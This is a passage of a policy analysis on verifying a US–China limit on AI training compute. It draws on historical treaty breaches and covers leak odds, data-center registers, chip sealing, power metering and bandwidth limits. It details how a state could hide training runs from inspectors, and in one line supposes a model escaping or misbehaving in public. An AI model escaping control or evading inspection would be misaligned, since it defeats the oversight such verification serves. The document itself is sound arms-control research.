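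The choice of pools can also make the index too high or too low. Suppose the partner pools handle 40% of the world's mining and have 20% of their capacity in China, while other pools have only 10% of theirs there. The index would show 20%, but the true share would be 14%.

More recent estimates come from the mining industry. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), citing Reuters, ranked China third in the world with 14% of Bitcoin mining and reported that miners were using cheap electricity and surplus data centers in provinces such as Xinjiang. Bitcoin News gave 14.05% for the last quarter of 2025, up slightly from 13.8%. The share looks lower than in 2022, but the whole network had grown several-fold, so mining in China had almost certainly increased.

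Equipment sales also suggest that bitcoin mining has revived in China. The mining-machine manufacturer Canaan earned more than half of its quarterly revenue in China in 2025, compared with 2.8% in 2022, according to a summary of the Reuters report in Boorghani's *China Regains 14 % of Global Bitcoin Mining Share in Surprise Revival*. The sales figures are useful evidence because they don't depend on internet addresses, and because mining machines have no lawful use in China that would explain the purchases.

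Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* (2025) put China's hashrate at 145 exahashes, or 145 billion billion guesses, a second. If the machines use about 20 joules for every trillion guesses, which is typical of fairly recent models, they draw:

145 million trillion guesses a second × 20 joules per trillion ≈ 2.9 billion watts

That is 2.9 gigawatts, about as much as 29 clusters of 100,000 H100s each would use. The estimate is rough, but mining, which the central government had banned four years earlier, was apparently using as much power as a large AI industry. The 2021 campaign shut down the visible sites, but miners later returned.

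It is unclear whether Beijing was unable to stop the miners or no longer cared much. The ban officially remained in force, but surplus electricity and empty data centers gave local governments a reason to be lenient. If central officials knew about the mining and let it continue, it was closer to a breach the state permitted than to one it could not stop. Foreign observers could not tell which was the case from a map of hashrate.

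A compute limit would be easier to enforce than the mining ban in one respect, because mining machines work independently and can be scattered among small sites, while a large training run works best on thousands of chips with fast links between them. But outsiders would find the training run harder to detect. To get paid, a miner has to send results to a pool, which is often abroad, whereas a developer can train a model without sending anything out of the building. The Cambridge index was also wrong when miners violating the ban had the most reason to hide. If outsiders relied on similar data to monitor AI compute, the data might show the fewest violations just after a limit took effect.

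### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet government ran its biological weapons program itself, unlike the foam makers and miners, who were violating central bans. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and producing such weapons. According to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), Moscow signed the convention and then, starting in the mid-1970s, built Biopreparat, a large research organization for the program that it claimed was civilian. A small group in the General Staff ran the program's military side.

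Biopreparat's laboratories posed as parts of a commercial organization while employing several thousand scientists and technicians on potential weapons, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. The cover story worked because a laboratory studying plague or anthrax could be developing a vaccine, which requires much of the same equipment as developing a weapon. The Soviet military also developed virulent strains of smallpox and mass-produced the virus (Chas, 2022).

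Western governments had an early warning in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected weapons research but could not prove it from outside, and the Soviet explanation stood for another decade.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. He told the British that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A second senior insider, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992 and gave more details. Chas credits the two men with revealing the program's full extent.

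Pasechnik's account did not immediately settle the matter. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the account when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in May 1990, about seven months after the defection. In January 1993, The Spectator (1993) wrote that the British press had never before mentioned Pasechnik's name.

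Hoffman used internal Soviet documents to reconstruct how Moscow responded. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the foreign ministry backed down within a day. After the protest in May, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a very selective account of the program. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to the world and to each other, including Gorbachev. He leaves open how much Gorbachev already knew.

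That August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. After long negotiations, the British and Americans first visited the laboratories in January 1991 and left even more suspicious. The Kremlin acknowledged the program only after Boris Yeltsin became president of Russia, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001).

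An AI data center would be about as ambiguous from outside as Biopreparat's laboratories were. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was an accident, and a secret training run has no obvious equivalent. A model might escape or misbehave in public, but a foreign government could not rely on that to reveal the training run.

The documents also suggest that a breach could happen without the leadership ordering it or knowing about it. If the army told a Chinese leader that nobody was exceeding a compute limit, he could sincerely assure Washington of this, but his assurance would be very weak evidence of compliance.

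### How many people have to keep the secret

Since insiders exposed the Soviet program, a natural hope is that they would also expose a secret AI project. Their chance of doing so depends partly on how many people know and for how long. If each person has the same small chance p of defecting or leaking in a year, and n people keep the secret for t years, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

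FAS estimates that between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. If 2,000 people understood the program for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, there was one known high-level defection in 30,000 person-years, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 30,000 per person.

At that rate, a secret training project would have a 0.7% chance of exposure if 200 people knew its purpose for a year. The chance would be about 6% if modern AI researchers were ten times as likely to talk, and about 49% if they were a hundred times as likely.

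One defector is far too little evidence for a reliable defection rate, and people don't decide independently, since the same scandal or change of leader might push several to leave. AI researchers probably have more foreign contacts and better job prospects abroad than Soviet biologists did. But Pasechnik was able to defect because he was traveling, and a government could keep a small team from traveling for a year. Engineers and builders who didn't know a site's purpose would help foreign intelligence less, although they might still mention an unusually large order of chips.

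The number of people needed also depends on the kind of breach. A company breaking the CFC ban had to find customers, so undercover investigators could find the company. A cloud provider that secretly rented out chips for undeclared runs would be exposed in the same way, but a ministry training a model for its own use would not, because it would not need customers.

### Delays measured in months and years

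In the CFC and bitcoin cases, outsiders worked partly from public data, so these dates are when they published their findings. Intelligence agencies may have known about any of the three breaches earlier.

| Case | Start of the breach | First public or outside sign | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | About 2013 | May 2018, study of global emissions | 2019, increase traced to eastern China |
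| Bitcoin mining | June 2021, if some miners never stopped | May 2022, Cambridge update | 2025, industry estimates and equipment sales |
| Soviet biological weapons | Mid-1970s | 1979, anthrax outbreak | October 1989, Pasechnik's defection |

The shortest delay, for bitcoin, was about 11 months. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes 29 days. Even with an 11-month delay, evidence would reach Washington long after the model was finished. It might support sanctions but would not give the warning that the reference agreement is meant to provide.

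A dedicated verification agency should be faster than the Cambridge index or the scientists who discovered the CFC emissions. The index was a research project with voluntary partners, and the scientists were tracking the recovery of the ozone layer, with few stations near the likely sources. Attention and money can fix some of these limitations, and after the discovery the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved to expand measurements in key regions, according to the University of Bristol. For a compute limit, more money would buy better satellite coverage and more intelligence officers, but it could not create a signal as distinctive as CFC-11.

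The three cases are a poor basis for estimating how often governments cheat or get caught. They were chosen because the state had control and outsiders did not detect the breach promptly, so they exclude agreements that states kept and breaches that outsiders caught quickly. They also cannot include breaches that nobody ever discovered, so the true delays may be longer than those in the table.

The three cases are also only loosely comparable to AI. The foam makers and miners wanted profit, and Beijing had little to lose from closing them down. A frontier model might matter to national security, which would give the leadership more reason both to enforce a limit against companies and to exempt its own projects. Only the Soviet case involved a breach ordered by the state, so the cases give no direct evidence of how China would behave if it decided to break a compute limit itself.

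## Does central control make limits easier to check?

Central control can help a government enforce a limit or hide a breach. Stricter control might have let Beijing stop the foam makers years earlier, but it would only have helped Moscow keep the Soviet weapons program better hidden. The argument that central control would help foreigners verify a compute limit rests on four claims: China would have fewer and larger sites to inspect, it would already have a national register of them, one authority would be answerable for any breach, and that authority could order private companies to admit inspectors. All four are partly true, but they mostly concern data centers that China has declared. Central control probably makes verification harder for undeclared ones.

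### Fewer, larger sites

Suppose China declares 50 data centers, a forbidden training run is under way at one of them, and inspectors visit ten at random. They have a 20% chance of visiting the right one. If China declares 500, the chance falls to 2%. If the run is at an undeclared site, the chance is zero, even if the inspectors visit every declared site.

Both list sizes are realistic. At the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips, and its scheduling platform monitored 1,129 facilities. The example also assumes that inspectors recognize a violation when they see one. Their ability to do so depends on their equipment.

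Repeated visits help detect slow violations. If inspectors pick ten sites at random each month from a list of 50, they have an 87% chance of visiting the site of a nine-month training run at least once (1 − 0.8⁹). With 500 sites, the chance falls to 17%. But a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s leaves time for only one round of visits.

The comparison flatters large sites, though. If each of the 500 sites is a tenth the size of the 50, a violator needs ten of them to do the same work. When k of N sites are in violation and inspectors visit n, the chance that they visit at least one violator is:

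1 − (ways to choose n sites from the N − k innocent ones) ÷ (ways to choose n sites from all N)

If ten of 500 sites were violating the limits, ten random visits would have an 18% chance of finding at least one violator, almost the same as if one of 50 were. Having fewer sites therefore barely improves the chance of detecting a run of a given size through random sampling. The main advantage of fewer sites is that inspectors might not need to sample at all, since they could keep a permanent team at each of 50 sites but probably not at each of 500.

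A state could still show inspectors its 50 big sites and train on small, undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organization RAND, that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which makes hidden ones harder to find. They think that tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers could still work, because neither method depends on the size of the site.

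A stricter rule would also help. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring and move the smaller clusters into a manageable number of sites. Governments would register clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day and those of 100 by the hundredth. After that, someone would still have to find any room full of AI chips elsewhere, but inspectors would not have to work out what the chips had been doing, because keeping them there would itself be a violation.

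Central control only partly explains why AI sites are large. Companies also build large sites without a planner's orders, such as Colossus 2 in the United States, because large training runs work best on chips that are close together. Beijing's particular advantage is that it could order the owners of small clusters to give them up or move them, if local governments cooperated.

### A register that Beijing wrote

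A compute agreement would need a declaration much like the returns from China's 2025 survey of data centers, and many countries would have to compile one from scratch. But the government under inspection would write the declaration, and it could hide a cluster by leaving it out and reporting everything else truthfully. Inspectors could then confirm every entry without discovering the omission.

The best reply is that a detailed register is hard to falsify consistently. Suppose a declared site has 20,000 chips and the government secretly moves 5,000 of them elsewhere. If the register still shows 20,000, inspectors will find only 15,000 at the site. If officials change the entry to 15,000, the national total will fall 5,000 short of what chipmakers sold. Officials could claim that the missing 5,000 had failed, but inspectors could ask to see the broken chips. The draft treaty suggests that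 governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction. If 5% of a national stock of 2 million chips failed in a year, unproven claims about scrap could conceal a cluster of 100,000.

Several outside records could expose a false entry, but fewer could reveal a missing site.

| Register entry | Record to compare it with | Who holds the record | Could it reveal an omitted site? |
|---|---|---|---|
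| Imported chips | Sales by Nvidia, AMD and server makers | Mostly foreign companies | Only as a shortfall in the national total |
| Chinese chips | Deliveries by Huawei and its competitors | Chinese companies | Only as a shortfall, if the records are honest |
| Location and size | Satellite images | Foreign governments and companies | Yes, above about 10 megawatts if nobody disguises the site |
| Power use | Electricity bills and meter readings | State-owned grid companies | Yes, if Beijing shares complete records |
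| Buildings and equipment | Orders for generators, transformers and cooling units | Chinese and foreign suppliers | Yes, if a supplier outside Beijing's control knows the destination |
| Staff and activities | Private interviews | The employees | Yes, if someone who knows is willing to talk |

The draft treaty would collect several years of sales records from chip and server companies and let foreign inspectors check samples. The assumption is that even most classified projects will have bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point. This is plausible for legal imports, but official records no longer track smuggled chips, and the Chinese government could influence Huawei's records.

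Such influence matters because checks work best when they are independent. If a false entry has a 70% chance of surviving each of four independent checks, it has only a 24% chance of surviving all of them (0.7⁴). But if the government controls three of the four records and changes them to match the false entry, only one independent check remains and the entry has a 70% chance of surviving. Central control can therefore make a register both more complete and easier to falsify.

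Foreign inspectors might prefer China's current system, in which the industry ministry and the National Data Administration run separate platforms. Inspectors could compare the two lists site by site, and anyone hiding a data center would have to remove it from both. The industry ministry's plan for "one ledger" would help Beijing govern but could eliminate this check. Inspectors could also compare later declarations with the 2025 returns, which operators submitted when they had no compute limit to evade. If a large site appeared in those returns but not in a later declaration, its absence would need an explanation.

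### One authority to blame

Firm control makes it harder for Beijing to blame a rogue company for violations, so it would be answerable for them. Washington would know whom to confront, and Beijing would have a strong reason to police its companies.

China's record makes the rogue-company excuse more believable than this argument suggests. The CFC-11 makers, the officials who blocked air monitors in Xi'an and the bitcoin miners all broke central rules. In the probability model with tight control and equal chances of detection (q = 0.10, e = 0.05), 31% of the breaches that outsiders detect are unauthorized, so a foreign government would be wrong to blame the leadership every time.

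The excuse that local officials acted without Beijing's knowledge becomes less plausible as the breach grows. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents built from Huawei chips would need about 210 megawatts of power and roughly a ninth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. A provincial governor could hardly arrange that without anyone in Beijing noticing. The cryptocurrency miners used far more electricity, but they spread their machines across many sites and did not compete for the country's scarcest chips.

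An agreement could also make the excuse irrelevant. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space. If a compute agreement had a similar clause, Washington could demand an end to a forbidden run without first proving who had ordered it.

Strict responsibility, however, gives a government reason to hide the breaches it discovers, because it expects to be punished for every one. If Chinese officials found a rogue training run and kept quiet to avoid sanctions, the state would be knowingly permitting a breach it had not authorized. Milder consequences for self-reported breaches would reduce the temptation. In any case, foreign governments can hold Beijing responsible only for breaches that somebody has found.

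### Ordering companies to admit inspectors

Beijing could probably get foreign inspectors into any civilian data center in China within days. It owns the telecom carriers, and Alibaba or ByteDance would be unlikely to defy an order from the leadership. A government in a country where companies can challenge searches in court might sign an agreement and then spend months getting inspectors in. China has already admitted international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and to some civilian nuclear facilities.

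Fast access is valuable because an operator can delete job records in minutes. The draft treaty gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another country's concern and five days to clarify it, compared with ten days for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A ministry that can telephone the operator should meet those deadlines.

But a government that can order a company to admit inspectors can also control what they see. It could have the operator move a forbidden job before the visit, coach the engineers, or say that a locked hall belongs to a military tenant. An agreement can guard against this by letting inspectors choose the sites, arrive at short notice and bring their own instruments. These protections would come from the agreement's terms rather than from central control, and Beijing would have to accept them.

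Beijing's power to compel cooperation is most useful when it wants an inspection to succeed, as it might if it suspected a company of cheating. It is much less useful against a breach that Beijing ordered. At military sites, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, would have to order that inspectors be admitted. Xi could give that order, but he might also have approved the secret run.

### What the same authority could hide

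A company that broke the limit on its own would have to acquire chips, explain its power use, falsify its return and hope that no inspector came. The government could do all this with far less risk. It could divert chips before they reached the register, have the grid company record the site as a factory, and keep local regulators away. It would also know which sites the foreign inspectors had asked to visit. To counter this kind of disguise, the draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, because smelters use about as much power as large data centers.

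Every such step requires people, who may leak what they know. Baker and colleagues list who would know about each kind of violation. If a state misused a declared cluster, the researchers, some officials and the cluster's managers would know. If it built an undeclared one, construction crews, guards, maintenance workers, chip and power suppliers, and finance and procurement staff could also have useful information. Leaks are therefore especially useful for finding undeclared sites, where inspections help least.

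Published papers on well-known models suggest how many people work on one. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, including 85 core contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and ran the data centers. The next table uses illustrative rates to show the chance that at least one person tells a foreign inspector, if each decides independently.

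| People who know | 1 in 100 would tell | 1 in 1,000 would tell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 85 | 57% | 8% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |

A state can lower the chance by frightening people, which moves it from the middle column to the right one, or by telling fewer of them. Doing both could cut the chance from 94% to 2%. AI may make it easier to tell fewer people, since Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number needed to develop a model.

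Baker and colleagues propose a formal whistleblower program to counter such pressure. The host would regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the foreign inspectors, and everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors would show each employee the declarations about that employee's work and ask whether they were true. An informer might receive money or asylum. To discourage false accusations, the inspectors could pay only for claims they had confirmed. Baker and colleagues think the program is simple enough to set up quickly, but they are unsure whether it would overcome a determined effort to divide up knowledge and select loyal staff.

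China would be a hard place to run such a program. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Wang (2026) describes how the government has dismantled independent organizations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and punished critics. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. They also barred executives of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta. Travel bans could prevent disclosures like that of Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet biological weapons program on a trip to Paris.

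The press and courts would also help less in China. Wang notes that American environmental activists challenge data centers over their energy and water use. Their campaigns and lawsuits can make details about a site public, even though the activists have no interest in arms control. China lacks independent groups that could openly challenge both the state and its technology companies in this way.

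Repression doesn't stop every leak, however. In 2019 The New York Times published more than 400 pages of internal Chinese documents about the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. In 2024 files from I-Soon, a company that hacks for Chinese security agencies, appeared online. But the Xinjiang documents came out more than two years after the mass detentions began. A training run may take only a month, so a leak could come long after it had finished.

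### Would the rules bind only the United States?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the bluntest case against an agreement. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American research institute that published the article in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that the rule of law would make Americans more or less obey treaty rules, while Communist Party members would ensure that nobody in China did. They also assert that "Beijing intends to cheat".

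These are separate claims, because the first concerns what each country's institutions could prevent and the second concerns what China's leaders want.

The institutional claim is partly right. If Congress wrote a compute limit into law, American courts could enforce it against companies and sometimes against the government. Chinese courts answer to the Party, so they could not stop a breach that its leaders had ordered. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that even a treaty that binds the United States internationally is not enforceable in American courts unless it takes effect as domestic law by itself or Congress passes a law to implement it. Courts would also struggle to stop a classified program they didn't know about, so the rule of law is better protection against American companies than against a secret government project.

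American officials can also act without going to court. In the journal version of their article, Dodge and Hochberg describe a vaguely worded letter that the Commerce Department sent to the AI company Anthropic in June, which led the company to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release. American law and Chinese command do differ, but less sharply than Dodge and Hochberg suggest.

Dodge and Hochberg compare China with Germany after the First World War, which violated the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its army. This comparison further complicates their argument, because Germany was a democracy when it began secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the military cooperation, a Social Democrat denounced it in parliament, and the government fell. A free press and an opposition did reveal the breach,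 which is consistent with their premise, but the cooperation continued until 1933. In 1931 a German court convicted the journalist Carl von Ossietzky of treason for publishing an article about secret rearmament.

Even if the institutional claim were entirely correct, it would not show what the leadership intends. If Party members can make companies ignore a rule, they can also make them follow it, so compliance would depend on what the leadership wanted.

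Dodge and Hochberg infer China's intentions from its conduct in trade, a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the German and Soviet violations. They also argue that China is behind in AI and would like to slow everyone else down. The trade record and the espionage are reasons to raise one's estimate of q, the chance that Beijing would order a breach, but they do not show that it has decided to break an AI agreement. The argument about China's lag is even weaker, because a country that is behind could benefit from a limit that both sides obeyed if the leader would otherwise pull further ahead.

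The Chinese government rejects the charge about trade, saying in a 2018 white paper that it had faithfully fulfilled the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. American trade officials dispute this. Chinese officials also question American reliability, often citing Washington's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Openly withdrawing from an agreement is different from secretly violating it, but either way the other side loses the restraint it expected.

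These exchanges won't settle what either government would do under a compute limit, so much depends on verification. Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) This is a strong objection to limits on how people use a model, but a weaker one to a limit on training, which needs thousands of chips for weeks. They are still right that a training limit would be hard to verify today. Even Baker and colleagues, who are much more hopeful, expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

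### Do democracies keep agreements better?

If Dodge and Hochberg are right about institutions, democracies should keep their promises more reliably than autocracies. Political scientists have found some support for this, but the difference depends on the kind of autocracy and the kind of agreement.

*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) reviews the theory of why states comply with treaties. No world government can enforce treaties, so most have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side complies as long as it gains more from the agreement than from breaking it. A violator may lose the other side's cooperation and its own reputation. In a democracy, voters can add pressure if a treaty body publishes evidence of a breach and enough of them care. Simmons says this may help explain why liberal democracies often comply better. But the pressure weakens if the treaty's opponents dominate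 elections, which could easily happen with limits on AI.

The public also needs information. US law requires a yearly report on arms control, and the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers American compliance as well as that of other states. Such a report gives critics something to dispute, although its account of American compliance is the government's assessment of itself.

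In *Can you trust a dictator*, Chyzh (2014) divided autocracies into several types and found that most differed little or not at all from democracies in signing and keeping agreements. The exception was "bossism", in which one leader dominates a ruling party. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Governments of every type complied less when their partner was a boss than when it was a democracy.

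How we classify China therefore matters a lot. In the 2000s its leaders shared power within the Party and stepped down on schedule. Xi removed the presidential term limit in 2018 and has now led the country for 14 years. If China has become a boss regime, Chyzh's result supports some of Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism. The result would also predict worse compliance by the United States, because it would be dealing with a boss regime.

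Autocrats can make themselves more accountable if they choose to. *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020) argues that domestic constraints are usually stronger in democracies, but that leaders in either system can increase or evade them. Xi could, for example, make a public pledge that would embarrass him in front of Party elites if he broke it. But according to the same review, autocrats can't do this as easily, as often or as safely as democratic leaders. Control over the press also makes a pledge less risky to break, because the audience may never learn about the breach.

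The conference paper *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* predicts that officials in democracies will favor compliance more than officials in autocracies, but that the gap will narrow for technical agreements that respect a state's autonomy. A compute limit is technical, but inspections would intrude on the state's autonomy. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, Tobias Risse found that democracies support nuclear arms control more than other states do, but only when a democracy proposes it. By analogy, American allies might distrust a Chinese proposal for a compute limit even if its terms were good.

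The findings on compliance are hard to apply to secret training runs. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) argues that concern for reputation explains compliance with international monetary law. But investors can see when a government restricts payments, and reputation works poorly when behavior is hard to observe, as Simmons notes in the later review. Studies of compliance also can't count violations that nobody has discovered. If autocracies are better at hiding breaches, their records will overstate their compliance. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and many join those they would have obeyed anyway.

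An autocracy can still make a commitment more credible by paying for it in advance. Getting a treaty through the US Senate takes a two-thirds majority, so a president who tries shows some determination. China's legislature does not resist the leadership, which means that a signature reveals less. A costlier step, such as moving chips into monitored sites before the United States does the same, would reveal more. Suppose an American official puts the chance that Beijing plans to cheat at 30%. If an honest Chinese government would take the step 90% of the time and a cheating one 30% of the time, seeing Beijing take it should lower the official's estimate to 12.5%:

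(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125

The numbers are invented, but the method shows that a step is a good signal only if a government that intended to cheat would find it much less attractive than an honest one would. Opening the declared sites may fail this test if the government plans to cheat somewhere else.

### Declared and undeclared sites

Central control would have quite different effects on declared and undeclared sites.

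| Effect of central control | Declared sites | Undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger sites | Inspectors may be able to cover all of them | Helps only if small clusters become illegal and somebody finds them |
| National register | Tells inspectors where to go and what to count | Helps only through conflicts with records that Beijing can't change |
| One answerable authority | Makes it clear who must correct a breach | Does the same, but only after detection |
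| Power to admit inspectors | Gives quick access | Helps only if outsiders can name a place and Beijing agrees |
| Power to coordinate officials and companies | Makes it easier to stage a visit | Makes it easier to supply and disguise a site |
| Suppression of leaks | Removes one of several sources of evidence | Removes one of the few sources of evidence |

The power to admit inspectors helps almost only with checking declared sites. Having fewer, larger sites has the same limitation, unless the agreement also bans small clusters. The chip register is the main exception, because a shortfall in the chip count can indicate that an undeclared site exists, though not where it is.

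The overall effect depends on where a breach would take place. Let d be the chance that a state-ordered breach takes place at a declared site, a the chance of detecting it there, and b the chance of detecting it at an undeclared site. Then s, the overall chance of detecting a state-ordered breach, is:

s = d × a + (1 − d) × b

Suppose that a and b are both 0.3 under loose control, so s is also 0.3. Tighter control then raises a to 0.8, because inspectors have a good list and quick access, and lowers b to 0.15, because fewer people dare to talk. As a result, s rises to about 0.48 if d is 0.5 but falls to about 0.22 if d is 0.1. With these illustrative values, tighter control improves detection only when d is above 0.23.

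In practice d could be close to zero, because the leadership would choose the site after seeing where inspectors could go. Better inspections at declared sites would give the leadership more reason to build elsewhere.

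## Checking declared data centers without trusting the host state

Suppose China declares a data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s under the reference agreement. Half of it comes from 50,000 Nvidia H800s and half from 150,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs, which are about a third as fast. The equipment draws roughly 155 megawatts. China says that 40% of the site's capacity is training one declared model and that the rest is answering customers' questions. The joint secretariat has to confirm that the site is doing no undeclared training, even if the operator, Huawei, the grid company and the ministry are colluding to deceive it.

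The inspectors don't need to explain every operation. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, and the site supplies 876 million a year. To rule out one such run in a year, the inspectors have to account for about 92% of the hours. If the agreement set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99%.

### Counting, sealing and filming the chips

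Inspectors would start by comparing the hardware with the declaration, which they could do by sampling. With eight chips to a server, the site has 25,000 servers. If 1% of these were missing or held the wrong chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A count proves that the declared chips are at the site and not at a secret one, but it doesn't show what they are computing. It also reveals the building's layout and the mix of chips. If some of the Nvidia chips were smuggled, their serial numbers might lead American officials to the dealers.

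The count would be out of date as soon as the inspectors left, so they would put seals on the server cabinets and point cameras at them. A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet but doesn't prevent it. Technicians also have legitimate reasons to open cabinets, such as repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly 60% of them from problems with the chips. At that rate, the site in the example would have about 55 such problems a day. If many of these needed repairs by hand, some inspectors would have to live nearby, or technicians would have to replace the seals on camera.

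Scher and Thiergart also propose that both sides monitor the gates to see whether chips enter or leave. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk from 1988.

The inspectors would want to supply the cameras and seals, and the host would want to take some apart to look for hidden transmitters. Baker and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check recordings on site under the owner's supervision, so no live video would have to leave the country. The host could still hide a room full of chips from the cameras. Visits during construction would make that harder, but sites that are already running can no longer be inspected that way.

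Central control would speed up this stage because Beijing could order every operator to install the same equipment by the same date, but the order would not cover undeclared sites.

### Measuring power

Power meters show whether the chips are running. In a crisis, Beijing could order the site to shut down, and inspectors could watch its load fall from 155 megawatts to almost nothing. They would also need to check for generators on the site. This would be strong evidence that training had stopped, without revealing anything about anyone's models. But customers would lose their service, so a shutdown is mainly useful for a short pause while the two governments settle a dispute.

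While the site is running, meters can help inspectors establish how many hours the chips have worked. The inspectors then have to decide whether the declared work explains those hours. Suppose the operator declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that took 30 million H100-hours. At 40% of peak speed, the run should have taken about 21 million. The other 9 million hours would be enough for an undeclared run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the declared run may also have used all 30 million hours because the engineers achieved only 28% of peak speed.

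Baker and colleagues report that chips may achieve from less than 1% to about 90% of their peak performance, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors could narrow these gaps by studying similar training runs, but they are unlikely to get within 8% using meters alone.

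A state could fool software that tries to recognize training from a site's power use, because it could tolerate the slowdown of, say, 20% that disguising the work would cause. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the power and network activity of approved work. Afterwards, inspectors would look only for departures from that baseline, though they would need to see the code again whenever the operator changed its work substantially.

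Detailed electricity readings would reveal when a company trains its models and how busy its services are. The meters are simple enough for both countries to examine, so the bigger worry is power that bypasses them. Grid records would be a weak cross-check because state-owned companies hold them.

### Limiting and recording network traffic

Inspectors can learn more if they restrict how the chips communicate. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into small groups, perhaps of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else. Each group can run a trained model, but it can't contribute efficiently to a large training run.

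Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips makes conventional training across them impractical but still lets them generate text. Groups training the same model have to keep exchanging gradients, the adjustments to the model's internal numbers. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of gradients takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A group producing 100,000 tokens of text a second sends only about 0.4 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. A connection that carries 1 megabyte a second could therefore handle the text, but it would take more than two days to send one set of gradients, and a conventional training run needs many thousands of these exchanges.

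Inspectors could verify the restriction by checking the cables and network equipment, without reading any code. If the restriction covered the 60% of the site that serves customers, they could concentrate on the 40,000 H100-equivalents in the training halls. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 20% of the chip-hours available in those halls in a year, compared with 8% for the whole site, so they could tolerate a larger error.

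Limiting bandwidth looks like the best technical option for an agreement that has to start soon. One drawback is that images and video need more bandwidth than text. The limit would also have to fall as training methods come to need less communication. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method that exchanged data 500 times less often than conventional training in their tests. Beijing could impose the same layout on every declared site, which would make inspections easier, but the inspectors would still have to look for extra cables.

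The training halls need fast connections, so inspectors would have to check the traffic there instead of restricting it. They could install network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between servers. At 100 gigabytes a second, a reasonable figure for one server, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Traffic between individual chips is faster still, and tapping it would mean redesigning proprietary parts. Baker and colleagues describe a more basic problem, which is that nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

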